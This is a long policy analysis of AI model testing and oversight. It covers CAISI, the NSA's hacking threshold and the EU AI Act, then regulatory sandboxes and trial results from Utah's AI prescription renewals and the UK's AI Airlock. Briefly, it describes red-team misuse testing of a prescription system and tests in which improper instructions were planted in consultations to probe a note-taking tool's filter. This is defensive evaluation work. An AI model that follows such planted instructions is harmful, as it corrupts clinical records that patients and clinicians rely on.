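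It isn't clear why the White House let these two reports through, though it may have helped that both are about Chinese models. The text of the Kimi K3 report mostly refers to the best American models as a group, without naming them. For example, it says that four closed models had completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones", and that the most capable of them did so in six or seven attempts out of ten. It doesn't identify the four, so a company can't tell from the text whether its supplier's model was among them.

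Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, adds that six months earlier the Commerce secretary had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report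 informally to one of its offices.

Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, and the informality makes political interference harder to detect, since outsiders cannot tell whether a report is late because the scientists want another test or because an adviser dislikes the result. A written rule giving CAISI's scientists the last word on their findings would help, wherever the staff work.

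### The case for secrecy and the case for publishing

Security officials can point out that attackers learn from published tests. If a report shows that a free model can break into a weakly defended network, criminals learn which model to download. Rival developers can use a table of the tasks it failed to see what to improve. CAISI and its British counterpart published the Kimi K3 results four days before the planned release of the weights, so attackers learned of them at the same time as defenders. The NSA can also write harder tests because it knows about weaknesses in real systems that civilian testers may never see.

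These arguments are strongest for test questions, working attacks and unreleased models, and much weaker for the scores of a model that anyone can download. A competent criminal can test such a model in an afternoon, but a small water company probably can't, so the company gains more from published scores. UK AISI also publishes its own results, including a July report on the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. As long as it keeps doing so, the US will hide little by withholding its own results on such models.

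Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued for both agencies. In a letter of 26 June from Senator Budd's office (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". Open findings, he wrote, help American researchers and warn companies about unsafe Chinese models. (The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, but Budd wrote more than a month earlier.)

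OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also defended CAISI, telling reporters that it could do sophisticated testing and had good relationships with the leading developers. OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer a tester that it knows, that can't block a launch, and that publishes mostly about Chinese competitors.

The case for a shared public baseline is still good. When developers choose their own benchmarks, buyers can't easily compare the results, as the gap between DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro and CAISI's shows. Publishing results also lets outsiders question them. Anyone can notice that the two July reports disagree about GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, but a similar discrepancy between two classified reports might go unnoticed for years.

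A sensible division would have the NSA run the tests that need secret knowledge and CAISI publish scores for models already on sale, including American ones. The tasks and transcripts could stay secret. Budd's phrase "to the extent possible" would permit this, but it would also permit publishing nothing.

### Who checks the NSA

Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes.

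Ordinary statistical error could lead to a mistake. Suppose the NSA covers any model that solves at least half of 40 secret tasks, and one model solves 21 while a rival solves 19. With so few tasks, the margin of error on the first model's 52.5% score is about 15 points either way, so the result barely separates the two. The government would still ask only the first developer for up to 30 days of access. An outside assessor might insist on more tasks, or at least a second run.

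Liu proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services. Liu conceded that the extra step would take time and money but considered both manageable.

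The proposal's weakness is that these centres depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be freer to contradict a developer than to contradict the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Even so, adding a second group of experts who can see the data would be a real improvement.

Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take fewer resources and be hard to oppose on security grounds. A rule that a partner must, for example, run an essential service and be able to fix a serious flaw within a week would reveal nothing about any model. Publishing the criteria would help a rejected hospital group see what it lacked and make favouritism easier to spot.

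### The fear of delay

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, no matter who ran it. His argument has some merit because the American lead is short. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by six months overall and by four months in hacking. A 90-day wait would equal half of the overall lag and three quarters of the hacking lag, while a 30-day wait would equal a sixth of the overall lag and a quarter of the hacking lag.

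That comparison overstates how much a developer loses. While the government tests a model, its developer can keep improving it and use it internally to build the next one. The developer can also prepare for the launch, much as it would have done anyway. Its main loss is a month of sales, which matters more to a small company than to OpenAI. A fixed time limit also protects developers from testers who keep asking for more time.

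The administration still prefers agreements to rules. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised this approach on 29 September, when technology executives signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways", according to *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times). The Associated Press found in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor these promises.

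### Compulsory tests and the EU's powers

The main argument for compulsory testing is that a developer has the strongest reason to refuse a voluntary test when it expects a bad result, which is when the test matters most. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car testing, in which a federal agency runs cars into walls, publishes the data and sets safety standards. Publishing AI results carries a risk that publishing crash test results doesn't, because a hacking score might help an attacker. That risk is a reason to keep some results secret, but not to let a developer skip the test.

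The EU has chosen to compel developers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office normally begins by demanding documents. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

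A developer that refuses access risks the fine described in the first section. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the 3% limit is €600 million. Below €500 million in turnover, the fixed limit of €15 million is higher than 3%, so the maximum fine can be a much larger share of a small developer's turnover.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
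| Who tests | A civilian centre within NIST | The NSA, with CISA and the Treasury | The AI Office or experts it appoints |
| Which models get most attention | Those the developer agrees to share | Those past a classified hacking threshold | Those past a public computing threshold, or that the Commission designates |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty | No penalty | A fine |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
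| Who sees the results | The developer and government agencies, with a few public reports | The government, with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Mainly the Commission and the developer |

Under the Act, too, a developer can launch a model without a licence, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks once the model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can work that out in advance, and the Commission must publish a list of the models in the category. But the number measures only training computation, so a small model that is very good at hacking could stay out of the category until somebody notices. The NSA's threshold measures hacking ability directly, but developers have to ask whether their models meet it.

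Forcing developers to give access doesn't guarantee openness either, because the EU AI Act protects trade secrets and doesn't require the Commission to publish its test results. The European powers are also new, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office will need skilled testers to make good use of its legal rights. In the United States, CAISI has experienced testers but no legal right of access.

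### The Super Intelligence Force and Congress

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). None of these officials comes from the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI.

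The "Super Intelligence Force" reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. Counting from the announcement, its report is due around 1 February 2027. It will also examine how the government learns about AI breaches and hacks, and how it could respond better with the powers it already has. The reference to existing powers makes a proposal for compulsory testing look unlikely.

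The Department of Justice has since set up its own task force as the main point of contact. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating investigations into the misuse of AI and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

Congress may go further. Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would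 override only state AI laws that are less strict. The reported changes don't include a duty to hand models to government testers. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants more, including a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and quickly investigate AI system failures. It is unclear which committee would handle a testing law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, hasn't ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

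The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, so Trahan would probably have to reintroduce it. If it passed, Trump could veto it. To override him, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House, where they would have at least 259 seats, and up to 11 in the Senate, where they would have at least 56.

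## How a regulatory sandbox works

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm accepts supervision in exchange for something it wants from a regulator, such as a clear answer about what the law requires or permission to try a product that the law doesn't yet allow. This may attract firms that would never volunteer for a government test. The UK introduced the idea in 2016 for financial technology, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament. Studies suggest that financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and attracted venture investment, but neither result shows that customers were safer.

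### Advice, relief and computing power

Officials use the word "sandbox" for three quite different arrangements.

In supervised testing with advice, the law stays as it is. The vendor of the letter-writing tool runs a trial while a regulator watches and explains which rules apply. The trial can show whether the tool complies and what goes wrong when real people use it under supervision.

With temporary relief, the regulator suspends a rule for the length of the trial. The trial then has to test whether suspending the rule causes harm, as well as whether the tool is safe. This requires comparing cases handled with and without the rule, usually more of them than people expect. Suppose dropping the signature rule for benefit letters would double serious errors from 2% to 4%. If the office sends 300 letters under the rule and 300 without it, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7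 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss the doubling. The office would need roughly 1,140 letters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

A technical space provides data and computing power and does not need a regulator. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme, comes close to this. It has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to the Wilson Center. A team could use such a space to test how well a model reads case files, but not whether claimants understand the letters.

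### From application to exit in the EU

The EU's AI Act mostly offers the first kind, supervised testing with advice. Suppose the vendor wants to sell a European benefits office a version of its tool that also recommends whether to approve a claim. The Act treats such a tool as high-risk because it helps decide who receives public benefits.

The vendor first applies to a national authority. Article 58 of the Act, quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Detailed arrangements for, and functioning of, AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires sandboxes to be open to any provider that meets transparent and fair criteria, and gives the authority three months to reply. According to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek business report, the provider must also show that its product is not yet on the market or has changed enough to need a new check. The new recommendation feature would probably count as such a change. Small firms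 and startups pay nothing for the authority's guidance and support.

The vendor and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, methods, conditions and timetable. For the benefits tool, the plan might start with tests on 400 past cases, move on to 300 volunteers, and set an error rate at which the trial stops. The vendor is protected from fines only if it follows the plan. A vague plan is easier to follow than a precise one, so the authority has to insist on detail.

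During the tests, the authority advises the vendor, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the vendor's remedies work. It keeps all its normal powers. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the text of the law on ai-act-law.eu, lets the authority suspend the tests temporarily or permanently if no effective remedy is possible, but requires it to tell the AI Office if it does. The law also requires the authority to use its discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", which could make an official slower to stop a promising trial.

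The tests can take place on a physical site, online or both, as Germany's network regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

#### Using personal data

Data protection law normally limits the reuse of personal data that somebody collected for another purpose. Article 59 makes an exception inside the sandbox for systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, energy, transport and public administration. The conditions are strict. Among other things, the vendor must:

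- show that anonymous or invented data would not be enough;
- keep the data in a separate, protected environment with restricted access;
- avoid any decision that affects the people in the files;
- delete the data when the trial ends or the retention period expires;
- keep logs of the processing and publish a short summary of the project.

The vendor could therefore use old case files to train the tool to recognise contradictory dates, but not to decide those claimants' current payments. The data protection authority must also help supervise this part of the project, which is sensible because the authority that runs the sandbox may know much more about product safety than about privacy.

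#### Testing on real claimants

Under Articles 60 and 61, a firm can test a high-risk system in real-world conditions outside a sandbox if the market surveillance authority (the body that checks products on sale) approves its testing plan. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit answer. When a sandbox project includes a real-world test, the testing plan now becomes part of the sandbox plan, so the firm doesn't have to negotiate two documents.

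Under Article 60, a test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent, which they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. They must also be told how to ask for a decision to be reversed.

Reversing a decision protects some people better than others. If the tool wrongly recommends refusing a claim in March and the office corrects it in June, the claimant gets the money but may already have lost their flat. Consent is also weaker than it looks when the person asking for it works for the office that pays the claimant's rent. A safer design would have caseworkers decide each claim first and see the tool's recommendation only afterwards. The vendor would still learn how often the two disagree, and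 nobody would lose a payment because of the tool.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It extended the Article 60 route to AI in products such as medical devices. Under a new Article 60a, countries may also allow tests of AI in products like cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. These tests must meet many of Article 60's conditions, including consent and expert oversight. They don't have to meet the reversibility condition, presumably because some effects, such as a collision caused by braking, can't be undone.

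#### The exit report

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the vendor did, the results and the lessons. The vendor can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products, must take the documents "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

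So the report carries weight but is not a certificate, and how much it helps depends on the product. The maker of an AI medical device often needs a notified body's approval, and a good report could shorten that process by months. Developers of benefits tools generally assess their own products under the Act, so the report would help them most if an authority later questioned their work.

The report is of limited use to buyers because it becomes public only if both the vendor and the authority agree. Even the Commission needs the vendor's agreement to read it, and a vendor with an embarrassing report has good reason to refuse. The authority must publish yearly reports on its sandbox, or extracts from them, covering incidents and lessons, but a buyer such as a benefits office might not be able to tell from these which product had failed.

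A small trial can also show no serious harm by chance. If none of 300 volunteers comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

#### Who pays when something goes wrong

The vendor remains liable for damage that its experiment causes to other people, so a claimant who loses €2,000 because of the tool can still seek compensation. But the vendor faces no administrative fines under the AI Act if it follows the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

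This protection covers other laws only when the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the system and gave guidance. For example, a data protection authority that helped supervise the trial cannot fine the vendor for a privacy breach that happened even though the vendor followed its advice. But a consumer protection authority that had no part in the trial can still fine the vendor for breaking consumer law.

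The protection from fines may be of limited value to a small firm. For most of the duties on high-risk systems, fines are limited to €15 million or 3% of turnover, as they are for general-purpose models, but small firms face whichever is lower. With a turnover of €10 million, the vendor could be fined at most €300,000. A tool that wrongly refused benefits to 300 people could easily cost it more than that in compensation. The advice is probably the better reason for a small firm to join, since it can prevent both fines and compensation claims.

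### A later deadline and few open sandboxes

Each EU country originally had until 2 August 2026 to get a sandbox running. The Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. A country can set up its own sandbox, share one with other countries, or join an existing one that gives its firms equivalent coverage.

Progress was slow under the old deadline. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were building one, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. These figures add up to 26 of the 27 members. Spain's sandbox had taken in 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 its AI agency published guidelines based on the experience. The count is now old, but in April 2026 Marcelin still described Spain as the most advanced member.

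The delay arose partly because countries had to design their sandboxes before the Commission had settled the common rules. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and adopted the final version, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. National authorities therefore have less than nine months to adapt their plans, hire staff and open.

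Common rules matter because, as Marcelin warns, developers might deliberately choose the less stringent sandboxes. They have a strong incentive to do so in a single market, where a product that complies with the Act in one country can be sold in all of them. Marcelin also warns that some authorities will have more resources than others, and harmonising the procedure won't fix a shortage of engineers.

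The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to run its own sandbox for systems it supervises directly, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Smaller firms get priority there, although few train such models. A startup that builds on a large developer's model would normally go to a national sandbox.

On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed a separate recommendation that covers all sandboxes, not just those for AI, and goes further towards regulatory relief. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that sandboxes may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, and that countries should have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The recommendation isn't binding, so an exemption still needs a basis in some other law.

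### Relief in the United States and the UK

American schemes put more emphasis on regulatory relief. Under a law that Utah passed in 2024, a firm can negotiate a "regulatory mitigation" agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agencies that enforce the relevant rules. The agreement can give the firm time to correct a breach before it faces a penalty, reduce its fines, or specify when it must compensate users. Officials can fit the terms to the product, but users' protection depends on how well those officials negotiate.

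Texas created its sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025. A firm applies to the state's Department of Information Resources and describes its system, the expected benefits and its plan for dealing with harm. While the firm tests its system, the attorney general can't take it to court for breaking a rule the state has waived. The act's own prohibitions, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm, still apply.

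Neither state can waive federal law. If a Utah firm's medical tool needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, an agreement with the state won't replace that approval. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to let firms seek relief from federal regulations. A firm would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which would pass the request to the agency responsible. If the agency missed its deadline, OSTP would presume that the agency had no objection. If the agency refused, the firm could appeal to OSTP.

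Presuming an agency's consent when it doesn't answer in time makes the agency bear the consequences of delay, which would please firms that have waited years for an answer. But an understaffed agency could end up waiving a safety rule that nobody had time to examine. The appeal is also a concern because OSTP, which promotes American AI, could overrule agencies whose main job is safety.

In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to expand sandboxes as part of its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Wilson Center. In the same framework, the administration asked for a national standard that would override some state AI laws. If Congress did both, states would have fewer AI rules of their own to waive, and sandboxes would matter mostly at the federal level, where the AI Action Plan had called for regulators to enable them. Cruz's bill and the FRONTIER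 Act will both lapse in early January unless they pass first.

The British government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Firms would test AI products under licence while the government temporarily changed or suspended particular rules. The government asked whether it or individual regulators should run the lab, and said that protections such as consumer and workers' rights would stay in place. It will be hard to separate these protections from the rules that can be relaxed, since a rule on who may sign a medical report can both burden firms and protect patients.

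| Scheme | Who decides | What it waives | Duration | Reporting duty | Power to stop a trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Administrative fines, on conditions; some limits on reusing personal data | Limited, set for each project | Authority writes an exit report and yearly public reports | Authority can suspend or end testing |
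| Utah | State AI office, with the agencies concerned | Whatever the agreement covers, such as part of a fine | 12 months, extendable once by up to 12 more | Set in the agreement | State can end participation |
| Texas | Department of Information Resources, with the agencies concerned | State rules named in the approval, but not the act's own bans | Up to 36 months, longer for good cause | Firm reports every quarter | State can remove a firm that creates undue risk |
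| SANDBOX Act (bill) | OSTP and the agency responsible for the rule | Federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | Firm reports harmful incidents within 72 hours | OSTP can revoke the waiver |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Government or individual regulators | Particular rules, with some protections excluded | Temporary, length not fixed | Not fixed | Supervisor can stop the test, with possible fines |

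Sandbox waivers vary widely in length. A ten-year waiver lasts longer than most AI products have existed. A firm that has built its business around a waiver for that long will fight hard to keep it, and by then the waiver is closer to a private exemption from the law than to an experiment.

### The argument over waivers

One reason to grant relief is that some rules assume a person does the work. A law that requires every vehicle to have a steering wheel makes sense for human drivers, but it blocks a driverless shuttle even if the shuttle crashes less often. The signature rule for benefit letters may be similar. If officials sign 200 letters an hour without reading them, an automatic check of every date and amount could protect claimants better than a signature does, but the office would need a waiver to find out.

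Opponents of a waiver can answer that a rule may serve purposes its wording doesn't mention. The claimant also knows from a signature whom to blame, and the official who signs has a reason to care. That is a good argument for serving those purposes another way, rather than keeping the rule unchanged. The regulator could waive the signature but make a senior official answerable for the whole system and require that official's name on every letter.

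Supporters also expect regulators to learn which rules to change. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's September proposal, which led to the December recommendation, as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. This could work, but the evidence will favor loosening rules, because firms ask for relief from rules that cost them money and none will apply to test whether a new rule would make its product safer. A fair scheme would also use trials to look for missing rules, and EU authorities could include those findings in the yearly reports they must write.

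The main objection to regulatory relief is that users bear the risk while the firm gets most of the benefit. A claimant who receives a wrong letter gains little from what the regulator learns. Consent helps only if people can refuse without losing the service, and it does nothing for bystanders, such as a cyclist next to a driverless shuttle.

Ordinary practice also harms people, as when officials sign letters unread, but someone injured under the ordinary rules can often point to a rule that the firm broke. A waiver may remove that argument. The EU's approach seems better than a broad waiver because it spares the firm a fine but leaves the victim's claim for compensation intact. Regulators could also require firms to carry insurance. If an insurer won't cover a trial at a reasonable price, it has probably spotted a risk that the regulator should look at.

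Buyers can also mistake admission to a sandbox for endorsement. A vendor can truthfully advertise that its product was "tested with the government", and many buyers will take this to mean that the government found the product safe. A compulsory disclaimer, like the one NIST gives members of its consortium, would help a little. In the EU, though, a disclaimer would be slightly misleading, because the exit report does count in the product's favour. Publishing every exit report, with trade secrets removed, would let buyers see what the authority found.

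A less visible risk is that officials at the authority who have spent a year helping a firm improve its product may find it hard to fine that firm later, or to admit that their own advice was wrong. Having different staff handle enforcement would reduce the problem, but a small country may struggle to afford it. A World Bank study of financial sandboxes, which Marcelin cites, warned that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

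Waiving a rule is easiest to defend when the rule prescribes how people should do a job and the trial measures whether the job still gets done. For example, an agency could defend waiving the signature on a benefit letter if somebody counts the errors. It would be harder to defend waiving the claimant's right to appeal, because appeals are one of the main ways the agency would learn that the letters were wrong.

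## What sandbox trials have found

In January 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed a 12-month waiver of this kind, which lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, a job previously reserved for doctors and other licensed clinicians. The British and Spanish sandboxes mostly set out to learn how existing law applies to AI. So far, regulators have learned much more from these trials about their own rules than about how often AI products harm people.

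### Prescription renewals in Utah

A patient confirms online that they are in Utah and answers questions about their health. The system checks their prescription history, then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system covers 192 medicines for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't start a new medicine or change a treatment. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the trial also excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections.

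Doctors check fewer renewals as Utah's prescription renewal pilot goes on, but published accounts differ on when this happens. Healthesystems reports that a doctor reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, gives the same numbers. Becker's reports the figure as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. HLTH (2026) describes a first stage of 250 refills, then checks on 10% of cases and finally random audits.

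If the rule covered 250 patients in total, doctors would see little more than one patient for each of the 192 medicines before the advance checks stopped, and probably none for some of the rarer ones. A rule of 250 per class would come much closer to testing each kind of drug. The 250-patient version seems more likely, since the two most detailed accounts agree on it.

Doctronic's evidence before the launch came from 500 urgent care cases, in which the company found that its AI's treatment plan matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Urgent care is a poor guide to prescription renewals, because treating a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a blood pressure drug for another three months.

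The results from actual renewals were less tidy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72 and a doctor would have objected to six or seven of them. Once doctors review renewals only afterwards, prescriptions like those six or seven would reach the pharmacy first. (Pharmacists can still refer any renewal to a doctor, and Doctronic has to tell them which ones the AI made.)

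A doctor who objected to a renewal may just have been more cautious, so an objection doesn't mean the renewal was dangerous. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". But Doctronic supplied that analysis, and its own doctors did the reviews. The state has since started an independent review.

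The office had also received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a clinician had to approve every renewal, so this doesn't show how safe the AI would be without one. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

Outsiders found faults in both the system and the way the state had set up the trial. A third-party team that attacked the system reported potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse. The office thought that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard limits would block controlled drugs. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and urged the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That is a good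 answer for the first phase, but it won't apply in the second, when a doctor will no longer review every decision.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records. It weighed the advantages of access against the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison, although a human clinician with an incomplete record may also know the patient. A system that relies on prescription history and the patient's answers could miss a bad test result that the patient has forgotten or never heard about.

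### The AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI products that count as medical devices. It tests them in expert workshops, on prepared data, and in the places where people would use them. Output from the on-site tests doesn't affect decisions about patients.

The AI Airlock pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025. It attracted 40 applications, admitted five products and completed the work on four, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

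One of the four, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, looks up passages in national clinical guidelines before answering medical questions. It produced no hallucinations on 436 questions, while a baseline model without the lookup produced 23. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the result is still consistent with a true hallucination rate of up to about 0.7%. The MHRA warned that hallucinations may be rare in tests before release and recommended monitoring afterwards.

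Another company, Newton's Tree, tested a monitoring dashboard called FAMOS on 180 reports at two hospitals. At one hospital, it detected signs that staff were relying too heavily on the AI. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and level of experience had contributed to this. A test at two hospitals is too small to show how common the problem is, but the finding suggests that the same software could be safe in one hospital and less safe in another.

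The second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, received 51 applications and included seven products. All seven went through a workshop, and three also had about five months of testing. One of those three was TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Its maker certifies it as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, on the basis that it writes records and doesn't influence diagnosis or treatment. The company tested whether it does influence either one.

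TORTUS has a filter that blocks improper instructions typed by the user and a checker that compares the draft with the transcript and removes or corrects unsupported statements. The company tested simulated and real consultations with each safeguard on and off. The tests on real consultations ran in the background and didn't change the clinicians' own notes. A language model then judged whether any unsupported statement in a note could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. One flagged note recorded advice that nobody had given, to seek help if symptoms got worse. The table uses figures from the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) to show the share of notes with at least one such statement.

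| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Filter only | 42% | 30% |
| Checker only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The checker clearly works in both settings. The filter helped in the simulations, where the company had planted a problematic instruction in every consultation. But real users rarely type such instructions, and the company found no significant effect on real notes. The 30% in the table seems to contradict this, but it may be a misprint, because the standard deviation printed beside it (0.49) fits a share of about 40%.

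Laboratory tests alone can mislead. A developer who had run only the simulations would have concluded that both safeguards improved everyday notes.

Even with both safeguards on, one real note in five contained a statement that could sway a clinical decision. The company counted 53,681 consultations in a week of use, so at that rate nearly 11,000 notes a week would contain one. Clinicians have to review each note before they save it and will catch some of these statements. But the workshop participants expected people to read less carefully as they come to trust a product, and this one is accurate enough for that to happen, with about 99% of the content of its notes supported by the source.

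These results don't measure how often harm occurs. A language model did the judging, and the MHRA had found in the pilot that a model assessing another model's work may repeat its errors and biases. That finding came from Philips's use of one model to assess 4,000 synthetic radiology reports written by another. The developers also carried out all their own tests and analyses. TORTUS AI concluded that developers of all products of this type should consider a safeguard like its checker. That may well be right, but the conclusion also favors TORTUS AI, which already has one.

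The other products raised questions that are hard to resolve under the existing rules. Octopath, which looks for cancer in tissue images, reportedly detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. Scoring the software by its agreement with pathologists would count those as mistakes. DeepX Health wanted to know how to monitor a skin cancer tool across skin tones when the UK has little data on some of them.

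The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concluded that human oversight can weaken over time and that makers should plan their monitoring before release. It also found that regulators can't judge the significance of an update from the technical change alone. For example, removing a doctor's confirmation step may make a product much riskier without changing the model.

Workshop participants in this phase couldn't agree where note-taking ends and advice on clinical decisions begins. Nobody set a rate of out-of-scope statements at which a product like TORTUS should move to a higher risk class. The government has since drafted rules that would let makers agree planned updates in advance, but they don't cover Class I devices, the class TORTUS is now in.

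An outside research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated the programme and found that participants were very satisfied, though this doesn't show whether patients benefit. Participants also wanted longer tests, which the technical experts said should last six to 12 months, and above all clearer guidance from the regulator. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) described the pilot's tests and reports as "only a snapshot" of the validation that the companies were doing.

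### Twelve systems and 16 guides in Spain

Spain invited companies with high-risk AI systems to apply to its sandbox between 23 December 2024 and 23 January 2025, according to the government announcement *The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call* (2024). A one-month window over Christmas probably favoured firms that already had somebody working on the AI Act.

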